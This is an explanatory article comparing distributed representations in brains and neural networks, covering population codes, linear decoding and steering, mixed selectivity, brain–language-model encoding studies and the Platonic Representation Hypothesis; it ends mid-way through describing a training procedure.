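# Distributed representations in brains and in neural networks, and what decoding one tells us about the other

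## What a distributed representation is, and how it is read and changed

A distributed representation is a pattern of activity across many simple elements that together carry a piece of information. Each element also helps represent many other things. In a brain, the elements are neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses. Neuroscientists call the pattern a population code. In an artificial neural network (a network, for short), the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, the elements are units. Each unit takes in numbers, weights them, adds them up and passes a number on.

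Researchers can read and change patterns of activity in both brains and neural networks. A statistical model fitted to activity in a monkey's visual cortex identifies which object the monkey is looking at. A similar model fitted to the internal activity of a language model, a network trained to predict text, identifies whether a sentence is in the past tense. Applying an electric current to the brain, or adding a few numbers to the network's activity, can change what the system does next. Because of these similarities, people draw conclusions about one system from the other, mostly about brains from networks. Neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far such conclusions are justified.

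### Neurons, units and points in a space

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the link between brains and artificial neural networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that networks of these devices can do simple calculations. Most artificial units today output a graded number instead, but researchers still describe both systems by how active each element is.

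A recording of a hundred neurons at one moment gives a hundred numbers. Written as a list, they form an activity vector, which marks one point in a space with a hundred dimensions. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) applies the same construction to single neurons and to voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. A direction is a line through this space along which some feature grows. For example, if the point moves steadily one way as objects get larger, that way is the size direction. The distances between the points for different stimuli make up the representational geometry, which stays the same when all the points rotate together.

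The obvious alternative to a distributed representation is one cell per concept. The best-known evidence for this idea comes from recordings in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that some neurons there fired for a single person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. But experimenters sample only a handful of neurons, so one that responds to her is almost certainly one of many, and they can't show a patient every other picture that might make it fire.

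Brains also use more than one coding scheme. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that, in monkeys comparing numbers, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex (the front of the brain, which supports planning and decisions) responded only to number or only to the decision, while neighbouring neurons responded to various combinations. *The geometry of cognition*, a review of population coding, still treats studies of single cells as essential for interpreting what neurons respond to.

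### Two statements of 1986

The modern form of the distributed view has two sources from the same year, one in a monkey laboratory and one in cognitive science.

Apostolos Georgopoulos and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained rhesus monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others arranged around it in three-dimensional space. They recorded neurons one at a time in motor cortex, the part of the brain that drives movement. Of 282 neurons, 224 followed a simple rule. Each had a preferred direction, in which it fired fastest; it fired slowest for the opposite reach, and at intermediate rates in between. Write Cᵢ for the preferred direction of neuron i, an arrow of length one, and M for the direction of the reach. The firing rate is then

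rᵢ(M) = bᵢ + kᵢ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between Cᵢ and M, bᵢ is a baseline and kᵢ is the depth of the tuning. A cosine is a blunt curve. A middling firing rate is compatible with a whole cone of directions, and nobody could predict a reach from one such neuron.

Precision came back when the Johns Hopkins group added the neurons up. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its own preferred direction, with a length equal to the neuron's rate above baseline (below baseline, the arrow points backwards). The sum is the population vector:

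P(M) = Σᵢ [rᵢ(M) − bᵢ] Cᵢ

Across the eight reaches, P differed from the true direction by 15.8 degrees on average. In a second monkey, with only 12 usable neurons, the error was 30.4 degrees. Twelve neurons drawn at random from the first monkey gave a similar error of 29.7 degrees, so the second monkey's larger error was probably due to the small sample.

The sum P points in the movement direction M when the neurons' preferred directions Cᵢ are spread evenly over the sphere and their tuning has about the same depth k. Since cos θᵢ is the dot product of Cᵢ and M, each neuron adds kᵢ(Cᵢ·M)Cᵢ. Across N neurons, the components perpendicular to M cancel, leaving P ≈ (Nk/3)M. In related experiments, P pointed at the target before the arm moved, including while a monkey waited for the go signal.

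*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes neural network units with smooth, sinusoidal tuning to the direction of motion in a video. Together, these units form a ring-shaped population code. The code in the monkey's motor cortex has the same form, but it represents the direction of the animal's own arm movements.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) made the other statement in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter on how to build such systems. They contrasted their scheme with a local representation, which gives every entity its own element. A local scheme is easy to understand because its connections have the same structure as the knowledge it stores. They argued for patterns because of what patterns do without extra machinery, and their main example was generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning changes the connections leading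 out of the units active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" is a similar pattern over the same units, most of the changed connections also affect the network's output for gorillas, so its estimate that gorillas like onions rises too. A network with one unit for each kind of ape needs some additional process to get that result.

They also showed that blunt tuning can be an advantage, which fits the monkey data nicely. Imagine a feature as a point in a space of k dimensions, and let each of n units switch on whenever the point falls inside that unit's zone, a ball of radius r. As the point moves along a line, the set of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. The number of distinguishable positions along the line is therefore proportional to the number of zones the line cuts:

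a ∝ n r^(k−1)

Wider zones make the code more accurate. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. This method fails when the space contains many features at once, because every zone then contains several of them. It also fails when neighbouring points must lead to very different outputs, because they activate nearly the same units.

Hinton and colleagues accepted that different brain regions do different jobs. They described their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", meaning that the brain has separate modules with distributed patterns inside each. Their best psychological evidence was indirect. Distributed memories have strengths and weaknesses like those of human memory, which rebuilds an item from partial cues and sometimes gets it wrong. They worked from models and made no recordings of neurons. In separate work the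 same year, Hinton also showed that networks can learn distributed representations for themselves, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks.

### A worked example with three units

Three units are enough to show how a distributed representation is read and changed. Suppose they represent how dangerous and how large an animal is. Let danger have the direction d = (2, 1, 1) and size the direction s = (−1, 1, 1), where negative numbers mean activity below a resting level. The two directions are orthogonal (at right angles) because their dot product is −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

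An animal with danger 3 and size 1 puts the network in the state

x = 3d + s = (5, 4, 4)

We can read danger back from x by taking the dot product of x with d and dividing by the squared length of d, which is 6. That gives (10 + 4 + 4)/6 = 3. For size, the squared length is 3, and the same procedure gives (−5 + 4 + 4)/3 = 1. We can make the network represent the animal as more dangerous by adding 2d to x. The state becomes (9, 6, 6), and decoding it gives 5 for danger. Size is still 1 because the two directions are orthogonal.

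Reading either danger or size from the state requires combining units, because each unit mixes the two. Unit 1 carries twice the danger minus the size, and units 2 and 3 each carry the sum of the two. A small, dangerous animal with danger 3 and size 1 gives the state (5, 4, 4). A large, fairly harmless animal with danger 1 and size 3 gives (−1, 4, 4), so units 2 and 3 have the same values for both animals. An animal with danger 4 and size 3 gives (5, 7, 7), so unit 1 has the same value as for the first animal.

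The population vector is the same calculation on a larger scale. Its x-component is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's rate above baseline times the x-component of its preferred direction. This is the dot product of an activity vector with 224 entries and a fixed direction in 224-dimensional space. The y- and z-components are dot products with two other fixed directions.

If unit 3 is lost, units 1 and 2 still determine both features, since danger is (5 + 4)/3 = 3 and size is (2 × 4 − 5)/3 = 1. But the old formula, applied to (5, 4, 0), gives the wrong values, 2.33 for danger and −0.33 for size.

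### Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity

Neuroscientists say that cells like those three units have mixed selectivity, meaning that each neuron responds to combinations of several features. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) made the idea prominent in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects and then either recognise or reproduce them. The responses looked disorderly. After removing each individual neuron's selectivity to a given aspect of the task from the data, the team could still decode that aspect from the population.

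A toy case shows how that is possible. One neuron fires for object A in the recall task and for object B in the recognition task. Averaged over the two objects, it fires equally in both tasks, so its average rate does not distinguish them. A second neuron fires for object A in either task. Together, the two neurons identify the task, which is recall if both or neither fire and recognition if only one does.

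Mixing also lets later cells compute more functions. Suppose a downstream neuron should fire for A in recall and for B in recognition, but not for the other two pairings. If its inputs come only from pure cells, one for each object and one for each task, no set of weights will work. The weights of A and recall must together exceed the firing threshold, as must those of B and recognition, so the four weights must sum to more than twice the threshold. But the weights of A and recognition must together fall below the threshold, as must those of B and recall, so the same four weights must also sum to less than twice the threshold. Hinton and colleagues had made this point in 1986 with pairs of coordinates. Adding one cell that fires only for A in recall solves the problem, and *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information* describes the benefit as allowing simple linear readers to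 pick out complex patterns.

That advantage requires nonlinear mixing, where the response to two features together differs from the sum of the responses to each. The three units above mix linearly, so they would not have it. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that physiologists find purely linear mixing only marginally in real recordings, so the worked example illustrates the arithmetic of decoding but represents prefrontal cortex poorly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the 2013 result by pointing out that the recorded population reached the maximum number of dimensions only after resampling had enlarged it. A simulated population of pure cells with matched noise stayed below that maximum.

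The counterpart in networks is polysemanticity. In the image classifier ResNet50, unit 1929 responds strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and unit 1506 to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these cases to argue that polysemanticity follows from trivial linear algebra, since any set of directions can serve as coordinates and there is no reason for a network's features to line up with its units. The worked example fits that account, because each coordinate means one thing when activity is measured along d and s instead of along the units.

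The account oversimplifies some parts of a network, though. Barez and colleagues distinguish parts where nothing singles out the individual units from parts where each unit's output passes through its own nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In the second kind, the units are special coordinates, and rotating them changes the computation. The same is presumably true of neurons, since each has its own threshold.

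A second explanation is crowding, or superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Three dimensions hold at most three directions at right angles, so any further feature has to overlap with others. If "striped" lies along (1, 0, 0) in the worked example, a harmless striped animal of size zero reads 0.33 for danger and −0.33 for size. When few features are present at once, such errors stay small enough for the network to function. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from crowding and how much from rotation or accidents of training. They also cite a finding that random directions yield coherent-looking sets of top examples about as often as trained units do, which casts doubt on naming units by the images that activate them most.

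Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity overlap but are not synonyms. Mixed selectivity concerns combinations of variables that an experimenter has built into a task, while polysemanticity concerns properties that look unrelated to a human observer. Neural networks can show mixed selectivity too. In a recurrent network trained to judge either colour or motion depending on a cue, about 21.6 per cent of units responded to both the rule in force and the stimulus, according to *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*.

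### Decoders and encoding models, steering and stimulation

A decoder is a statistical model that recovers a feature from activity, while an encoding model predicts activity from features. In the worked example, "danger = (2 × unit 1 + unit 2 + unit 3)/6" is a decoder, and "unit 1 = 2 × danger − size" is part of an encoding model. The decoder shows that danger can be recovered, whatever else drives the units. The encoding model shows how much of each unit's activity danger and size account for, and a bad fit would mean that something else affects that unit.

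Neuroscientists who decode brain scans usually call the procedure multivoxel pattern analysis. AI researchers who decode networks call it probing, and the decoder a probe. In the standard linear case the recipe is identical:

1. Present a set of stimuli, for example pictures of faces and houses, or sentences in the past and present tense.
2. Record an activity vector x for each stimulus, from voxels in one case and from the units of one layer in the other.
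3. Fit weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c predicts the label.
4. Test the prediction on stimuli that played no part in the fitting.

Steps 3 and 4 don't depend on where x came from, so a program written for the scanner data would run unchanged on the network data. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) define a probe in a way that covers both cases. They report that neuroscientists were training such models in the early 2000s, and that several groups brought the idea to artificial networks around 2016.

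Researchers in both fields also prefer linear decoders, for a biological reason. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum, and Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen note that a single neuron could plausibly do the same. A successful linear decoder therefore shows what a downstream neuron might extract, but not that any neuron does extract it. By Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's definition, activity represents something only if downstream neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour, and testing this requires manipulating the activity.

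In a network, the manipulation is called steering. The researcher picks a vector v and a strength α, replaces the state x with x + αv while the network is running, and watches the output. Adding 2d in the toy example above was steering. Steering can be harder in a real network. In the video model with the ring-shaped code, the researchers could steer the direction of motion only by manipulating dozens of orthogonal dimensions that their probes had found.

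In a brain, experimenters manipulate the state by stimulating neurons with electric current or, in animals whose neurons carry light-sensitive proteins, with light. An electrode excites whatever lies near its tip, so the experimenter cannot add exactly 4, 2 and 2 to the three units. Suppose the current reaches only unit 2 and raises it by 3. The state goes from (5, 4, 4) to (5, 7, 4), and the readings become 3.5 for danger and 2 for size. Both have changed, size more than danger. Units 2 and 3 also now differ, which would never happen in response to an animal, whatever its danger or size.

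### How brains and networks differ physically

The shared vocabulary hides large differences in the things described.

- Neurons communicate in spikes, all-or-none pulses that vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next. The "activity" of a neuron is usually a count of spikes over some fraction of a second. A unit outputs a number, and on the same input it normally outputs the same number again.
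- Brains contain a great variety of cell types. A layer of a network consists of many copies of one simple element.
- Brain areas send signals back to the areas that feed them. The transformer, the design behind current language models, has no recurrent state of this kind. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, it takes in the whole input sequence in one forward pass. (When it writes, each word it produces does become part of its next input.) Recurrent networks, an older design, do carry a running state forward.
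- Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, while an algorithm computes how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it. Nobody has established what rule or rules brains use.
- Brains learn inside a body that moves, gets hungry and can come to harm. A model that learns from text alone has no such history, and it can show. Keller and Eisenmann describe tests in which older language models misjudged what a person would believe about the contents of a transparent bag, and in which many such errors disappeared once the experimenters spelled out what transparency implies. Many newer models take in images and sound as well, which narrows this gap but does not supply a body.
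- Researchers have full access to a network whose weights they hold. They can record every unit, rerun the same input a million times and change any number exactly. From a brain they get a small, noisy sample, such as 224 neurons out of the many millions in motor cortex, or voxels that each blur together a very large number of cells. Ivanova and colleagues add that causal manipulations in brains are typically less precise than those in networks.

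### The analogy as an argument

Brains produce behaviour from patterns of activity over many neurons, and neural networks produce theirs from patterns over many units. In both, decoders recover features that people can name, and pushing the activity along certain directions changes behaviour. The argument from analogy is that, because of these similarities, what researchers find by decoding one system is evidence about the other.

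The premises are reasonably well supported, but they are not enough to establish the conclusion, because the same tools can work on two systems that have little else in common. Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating four claims of quite different strength, about method, format, content and mechanism.

The claim about method, that the same tools work on both brains and neural networks, is a weak one because these tools work on many kinds of data. For example, a linear decoder can also recover the time of day from the pixels of a street camera.

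The claim about format is that both systems encode features in the same form, for instance as directions that can be read with a weighted sum. A second three-unit network that used the same directions, (2, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), for loudness and pitch would share the animal network's format but none of its content.

The claim that both systems have the same content means that they represent the same features. Suppose a network had ten units for ten levels of danger, with exactly one active at a time, and ten more units for size. It would represent the same features as the worked example, but in a different format.

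The claim about mechanism is that both systems compute their features by the same steps and use them in the same way. Two networks could both represent the same tiger as (5, 4, 4), with the same directions for danger and size, and a decoder for danger would read 3 in both, but their mechanisms could still differ. One might compute the danger from the shape of the teeth and pass it on to units that trigger a retreat. The other might get it from the word "tiger" in a caption and not use it in any later step.

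## The view that brains and networks share a code

Some researchers hold that brains and networks encode information in the same form, so a network can serve as a model of the brain's code. The cautious version is only that they share a format. The bolder version is that all sufficiently capable systems, living or artificial, end up with nearly the same representational geometry. Both versions assume a view about what kind of thing explains thinking.

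### Circuits and spaces

Two styles of explanation discussed in the philosophy of neuroscience are named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes, and John Hopfield, who showed in the 1980s how networks of simple units can store memories. A Sherringtonian explanation describes how specific neurons are connected in a circuit and what each one does to the signals it receives. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space, and thinking as the movement of that point or as a transformation from one space into another. Individual neurons matter in a Hopfieldian explanation because they help make up the space.

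In one task, a monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of them drifting together, and looks left or right to report the direction of the drift. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area respond to the direction of motion and drive neurons in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence until one group reaches a threshold and the eyes move. In the Hopfieldian account, the population's state moves along an axis from "left" to "right", while its position on another axis tracks the strength of the motion. The second account fits better with the finding that many of the parietal neurons show no sign of adding up evidence individually, although the pattern appears when researchers combine their activity.

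The Hopfieldian style can also explain mistakes. In the memory experiment of Rigotti and colleagues, the activity of the prefrontal population varied along fewer independent dimensions on trials that the monkeys got wrong. This number of dimensions is a property of the population and isn't defined for a single neuron.

Describing activity as a point moving through a space makes it possible to compare a brain with a network. A wiring diagram of the cortex refers to cell types and neurotransmitters, and a language model has neither. A space of activity requires only a list of numbers that changes over time, which both systems have. But any circuit can be described this way, so it is unsurprising that the description fits both brains and networks. It is more informative to ask whether the two spaces are organised alike.

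### The starting point in vision

The modern case began with object recognition. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) compared many networks from one family of layered designs. The better a network was at sorting objects into categories, the better it predicted the responses of individual recording sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate brain's object-recognition pathway. The researchers had optimised the networks for recognition without fitting them to the recordings.

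*Predicting IT and V4 Neural Responses With Performance-Optimized Neural Networks*, a conference abstract from the same group, argues that performing the same task should produce a shared code. If IT cortex developed to recognise objects from any angle, then a network that does this well should resemble it.

The layers of a network also tend to match the stages of the visual pathway in order. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the early layers of an object classifier predicted V4, a middle stage of the monkey's visual pathway, better than the late layers did, and the late layers better predicted IT cortex, a later stage. To test whether the brain must build up its representations in the same sequence, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn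 non-hierarchical representations*. A network with a separate branch for each visual area predicted the scans accurately without learning a hierarchy, so accurate prediction does not require one.

Some Hopfieldians would also want more evidence before calling the activity in IT cortex a representation of an object. On their definition, a representation must be able to occur without its usual cause. A pattern that represents aeroplanes, for example, should occur when someone plans a flight as well as when they see an aeroplane. Experiments that only record responses to pictures cannot establish this.

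### One space for language

Linguists have traditionally described language with separate formal systems, such as features for speech sounds, trees for syntax and graphs for word meaning. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue that language models work without these divisions and that the brain probably does too.

They start with how a language model stores information. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into an activity vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, usually called an embedding. Different directions in the same space represent sound, grammar, meaning and context. In a simple case, subtracting the vector for "male" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "female" gives something close to "queen". Other researchers have recovered approximate sentence trees from the distances between word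 vectors. When a word appears in a context that is new to the model, its vector is a new point in the space, and the surrounding points determine how the model processes it. On this account, the geometry serves the function that linguists attribute to rules.

The model acquires this space by learning to predict the next piece of text from whatever in the preceding text helps. The word "game" therefore gets a different vector after a passage about sport than after one about poaching. To continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "were", the model has to match the verb to the plural "keys" rather than the nearer, singular "cabinet". It also learns regularities that no simple rule covers. English speakers say "he made her sad" and "he drove her crazy", but not "he drove her sad". Nastase and colleagues call such patterns conventions, and they hold that a language model learns all of grammar this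 way, including the parts that look like rules.

The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, finds the same kind of learning in language models, image generators and game-playing programs. They all improve by gradually correcting their errors, and they differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce the correcting signal. Rothschild takes this to show that such learning is powerful enough to account for a great deal of human ability, but treats whether people do learn this way as a separate empirical question.

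Population codes are common in the brain's sensory and motor systems, so it would be odd if language were an exception. In recordings from language areas, single neurons respond to mixtures of several linguistic features, and their responses depend strongly on context. A linear map from a language model's vectors can also predict patterns of activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area, for words that were not used to fit the map.

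Nastase and colleagues' most original argument is based on conversation. No two people have matching neurons, so one person's brain activity, even copied perfectly, would be meaningless in another's brain. Speakers of a language must therefore share the relations between patterns of activity within each brain. In one study they describe, Zada and colleagues recorded brain activity from pairs of epilepsy patients talking face to face, and used vectors from GPT-2, an early language model, to track what was being said. The content appeared in the speaker's brain just before each word and in the listener's brain just after it. If relations between patterns are all that two people need to have in common, a language model could have them too. But the argument does not establish how much two people must have in common, since people can talk successfully while understanding many words rather differently.

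Some evidence counts against this view. Certain neurons seem to respond to a single concept, and localised brain damage can remove one narrow ability while sparing the rest. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge the tension and suggest that models with sparser activity and a spatial layout might resolve it. They also concede that a person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train a recent model. A model also has exact access to thousands of earlier words, while a listener must compress each word quickly to be ready for the next.

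### A hundred hours of conversation

Proponents of this view rely mainly on *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space* (Goldstein et al., 2025). Goldstein and colleagues recorded four patients at a New York epilepsy unit who had electrodes inside the skull for medical reasons. The recordings ran day and night while the patients talked freely with family, friends and staff. They totaled about 100 hours, with 289,971 words heard and 230,238 spoken. The analysis used 644 electrodes, all in the left hemisphere.

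The team gave the same conversations to Whisper, a network that turns speech into text. Whisper has an encoder, which processes sound, and a decoder, which produces words. For every word, the team extracted three activity vectors from different stages of the network. They compressed each vector to 50 numbers and fitted a linear encoding model for each electrode, at 161 moments from two seconds before to two seconds after the word began. Then they tested the predictions on held-back stretches of conversation.

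| Vector | Stage of Whisper | Electrodes predicted while speaking | Electrodes predicted while listening | Main regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Input to the encoder | 64 | 46 | Superior temporal gyrus (hearing) and sensorimotor cortex |
| Speech | Top of the encoder | 274 | 186 | The same two regions most strongly, with many electrodes elsewhere |
| Language | Late layer of the decoder | 154 | 135 | Inferior frontal gyrus and angular gyrus |

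The correlation between predicted and actual activity peaked at about 0.5 for the speech vectors, and reached about 0.25 for the language vectors in the inferior frontal and angular gyri. Squared, these correlations give the share of the variation explained, about 25 per cent and 6 per cent. That is impressive for unscripted talk in a hospital room, but most of the variation remains unexplained, and an unknown part of that remainder is noise.

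The timing made sense as well. When a patient spoke, the language vectors predicted the inferior frontal gyrus best about 500 milliseconds before the word, and the speech vectors predicted sensorimotor cortex best about 200 milliseconds before it. When the patient listened, the order reversed. Prediction peaked about 50 milliseconds after the word began in the superior temporal gyrus, and about 250 milliseconds after in the inferior frontal gyrus.

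The regions were not sharply divided, since many electrodes carried information that matched both the speech and the language vectors. The language vectors also predicted brain activity better when the decoder had received the audio as well as the transcript, even in the inferior frontal gyrus. These results fit a single space better than a set of isolated modules.

Goldstein and colleagues then compared Whisper with the traditional units of linguistics. They described each word by a list of 60 yes-or-no features for its sounds, including its phonemes (the basic speech sounds of a language) and how the mouth forms them. A second list of 137 features covered the word's part of speech, grammatical relations, prefixes and suffixes. Whisper's vectors predicted brain activity much better than either list, and the lists explained very little beyond what the vectors did. The size of the vectors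 can't explain this advantage, because the team had reduced them to 50 numbers, fewer than either list has.

However, the comparison does not refute every symbolic theory, because the lists contain no information about what a word means and little about the conversation around it. A theory with symbols for meaning and context might have done better.

The traditional units could also be decoded from Whisper itself, although it had not been trained to label them. A classifier identified phonemes from the speech vectors with about 54 per cent accuracy, where chance was 4 per cent, and parts of speech from the language vectors with about 67 per cent, where chance was 20. Nastase and colleagues treat these categories as by-products of the geometry, and they warn that a construct can be decoded from a model without driving what the model computes.

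*Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates*, a scalp-electrode study, supports part of this view. Whisper's deeper layers predicted the recordings more accurately than standard acoustic measures or a measure of how surprising each word was. But adding the measure of surprise to Whisper still improved the prediction, so Whisper's vectors had not captured everything relevant.

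### What the predictions can support

Goldstein and colleagues offer two interpretations of their result. The encoding model may have learned to translate between two different codes, in which case Whisper is only a useful tool. Or Whisper and the brain may share computational principles. They lean towards the second interpretation because a simple linear map was enough and the symbolic features did much worse.

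Nastase and colleagues say that a successful linear prediction shows that the network captures features of the stimulus or task that the brain activity also encodes. It does not by itself show that the brain has "a similar architecture or algorithm". To show that, researchers would need experiments designed to separate rival models. Nastase and colleagues do argue that both systems have converged on a similar format, a distributed, high-dimensional population code, for solving the same learning problem.

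Prediction scores alone are not enough to support even this narrower claim. If a brain had one neuron devoted entirely to danger, a linear map from the three units in the worked example would predict that neuron perfectly, because danger is a weighted sum of their activity. The fit would show that the brain and the network both represent danger, but not that the network spreads it across units while the brain keeps it in one neuron. Mixed tuning in single neurons is better evidence of a distributed format. Mixed tuning at an electrode is weaker evidence, because an electrode of this kind pools many cells, and specialised cells lying side by side would look mixed too.

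Nastase and colleagues sometimes go beyond the narrow claim. They conclude that the success of language models stems from the same computational principles that govern brains, and they describe models and speakers as converging on a shared geometry. The Whisper study is compatible with both ideas but does not establish either.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the bold version of the argument. It proposes that different networks are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality that produced their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either are supposed to recover a model of the things that cast them.

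Researchers can compare two networks by building a table of similarities for each one, using the dot product of its activity vectors for every pair of inputs. The networks are aligned to the extent that the same inputs are close together in both tables. Rotating all of a network's activity vectors together leaves its table unchanged, so the individual units of two aligned networks can still respond quite differently to the same inputs.

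They identify three pressures towards agreement:

- **Many tasks.** Every task rules out some representations. A network that encodes only the shape of mushrooms may be able to count them, but it will fail at picking the edible ones if colour matters. Fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, and predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a huge number of tasks.
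- **Size.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express something close to it.
- **Simplicity.** Two networks can give the same answers and still differ inside. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple solutions, and that larger ones do so more strongly, which leaves fewer places to end up.

The argument depends most on the third pressure, toward simple solutions, because the other two still allow different internal routes to the same answers. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows this in a simplified network that can be solved exactly, where perfect convergence is possible but most of the solutions with the lowest error are not the shared one. Something about training has to select the shared solution. A solution that is simple for a network that learns by small adjustments to its weights may not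 be simple for a brain, whose learning rules nobody has established.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical sketch of where the convergence could lead. Imagine a world made up of separate events, and a network that learns by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. It does best when the dot product of their activity vectors matches, up to a constant,

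K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a) is how often observation a occurs, and P(a, b) is how often a and b occur near each other. K, the pointwise mutual information, is zero when a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they do so more often.

Suppose that waves, gulls and snowploughs each make up 10 per cent of observations. If they occurred independently, any two of them would make up 1 per cent of nearby pairs. If waves and gulls instead make up 4 per cent, K = log 4, or about 1.4. If waves and snowploughs make up only 0.1 per cent, K = log 0.1, or about −2.3, so the network must place waves much closer to gulls than to snowploughs.

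Suppose one network is trained on photographs and another on words. If every event has exactly one photograph and one word, and no two events share either, then the frequencies are the same in both media. The values of K are therefore also the same, and the two networks learn the same table of similarities from different data.

Huh and colleagues, for example, arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in images, and compared the result with the arrangement that language models learn from text. Both roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception.

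The one-to-one condition is strong, and real data routinely break it. Captions that call both gulls and crows "birds" lose a distinction that the photographs keep, and a photograph can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two representations can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In their tests, more detailed captions brought language and vision networks closer together. But their main comparison of the two kinds of network reached a score of only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. Gröger and colleagues have since challenged the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

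Huh and colleagues briefly extend the argument to brains. Citing Yamins and colleagues, they argue that brains and networks both have to extract the structure in images, sounds and text efficiently. Evolution shaped human vision for tasks such as detecting and classifying objects, and engineers train networks on the same tasks. If solving many tasks in a common world makes networks' representations more alike, it should also make brains' representations more like those of networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that larger models should match brain data better, as should models trained on more tasks and models that combine text with images.

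Huh and colleagues themselves mention another explanation for such a match. AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware. Networks might resemble brains, and one another, because of these choices. Their own argument also covers only systems that must do many things well. A network built only to predict protein structures could do better with shortcuts that don't belong in a general picture of the world.

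It is also unclear what the shared representation would represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers do not agree on what networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this difficulty to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in philosophy. Suppose a state occurs in response to horses and occasionally to cows at dusk. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. Similarity measures cannot distinguish these readings, because both fit the same pattern of responses. Two systems with identical similarity tables could both be tracking horses, or both be tracking something that usually accompanies horses in their data. Researchers would have to look at how each system uses the state to tell which.

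## The view that networks are experimental models and sources of hypotheses

A network can help explain the brain even if it does not resemble one. Researchers have full access to the network, so they can delete a part of it, retrain the rest and see what changes, which they cannot do with a person. On this view, their findings are hypotheses about the brain that only experiments on brains can test.

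### Networks as model organisms

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, contrasts language models with traditional computational models, in which a researcher writes down a suspected mechanism and checks whether it reproduces the data. A language model's mechanisms emerge during training, and researchers often don't know what they are. Toneva therefore compares such a network to a mouse or a fruit fly, which biologists have to study in its own right before they can learn anything about people from it.

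In one of Toneva's examples, language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, including regions that process low-level features of speech. This is possible because words with more letters tend to have more speech sounds, so a network that encodes letters also carries information about the sounds, which the auditory cortex tracks. When Toneva's group found and disrupted the word-length information inside a language model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

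Anyone who looked only at the prediction score might have concluded that the language model had learned something about speech. Toneva's group became suspicious because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In less familiar regions, researchers could easily miss a correlation like this one.

If a network fits the brain too poorly to be a useful model organism, Toneva proposes brain-tuning it, which means training it further on brain recordings from people listening to an audiobook or watching a film. Toneva reports that language models tuned on auditory data can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, using features beyond word length. Some of these features are still unidentified, and researchers could look for them in the network first and then test for them in the auditory cortex. But tuning a large network takes more brain data than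 a single study usually provides, and there is no settled way to match parts of a network to parts of a brain.

### Erasing the match with the brain

Researchers can also make a network match the brain less well and see what else changes. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did this with three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. They used two datasets of functional MRI scans, which track blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. In the other, six people read eleven stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

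The training worked as follows:

1. Two small predictors read the network's activity. One predicts words, and the other predicts the scans.
2. The scan predictor learns in the normal way, by adjusting its own weights to reduce its error.
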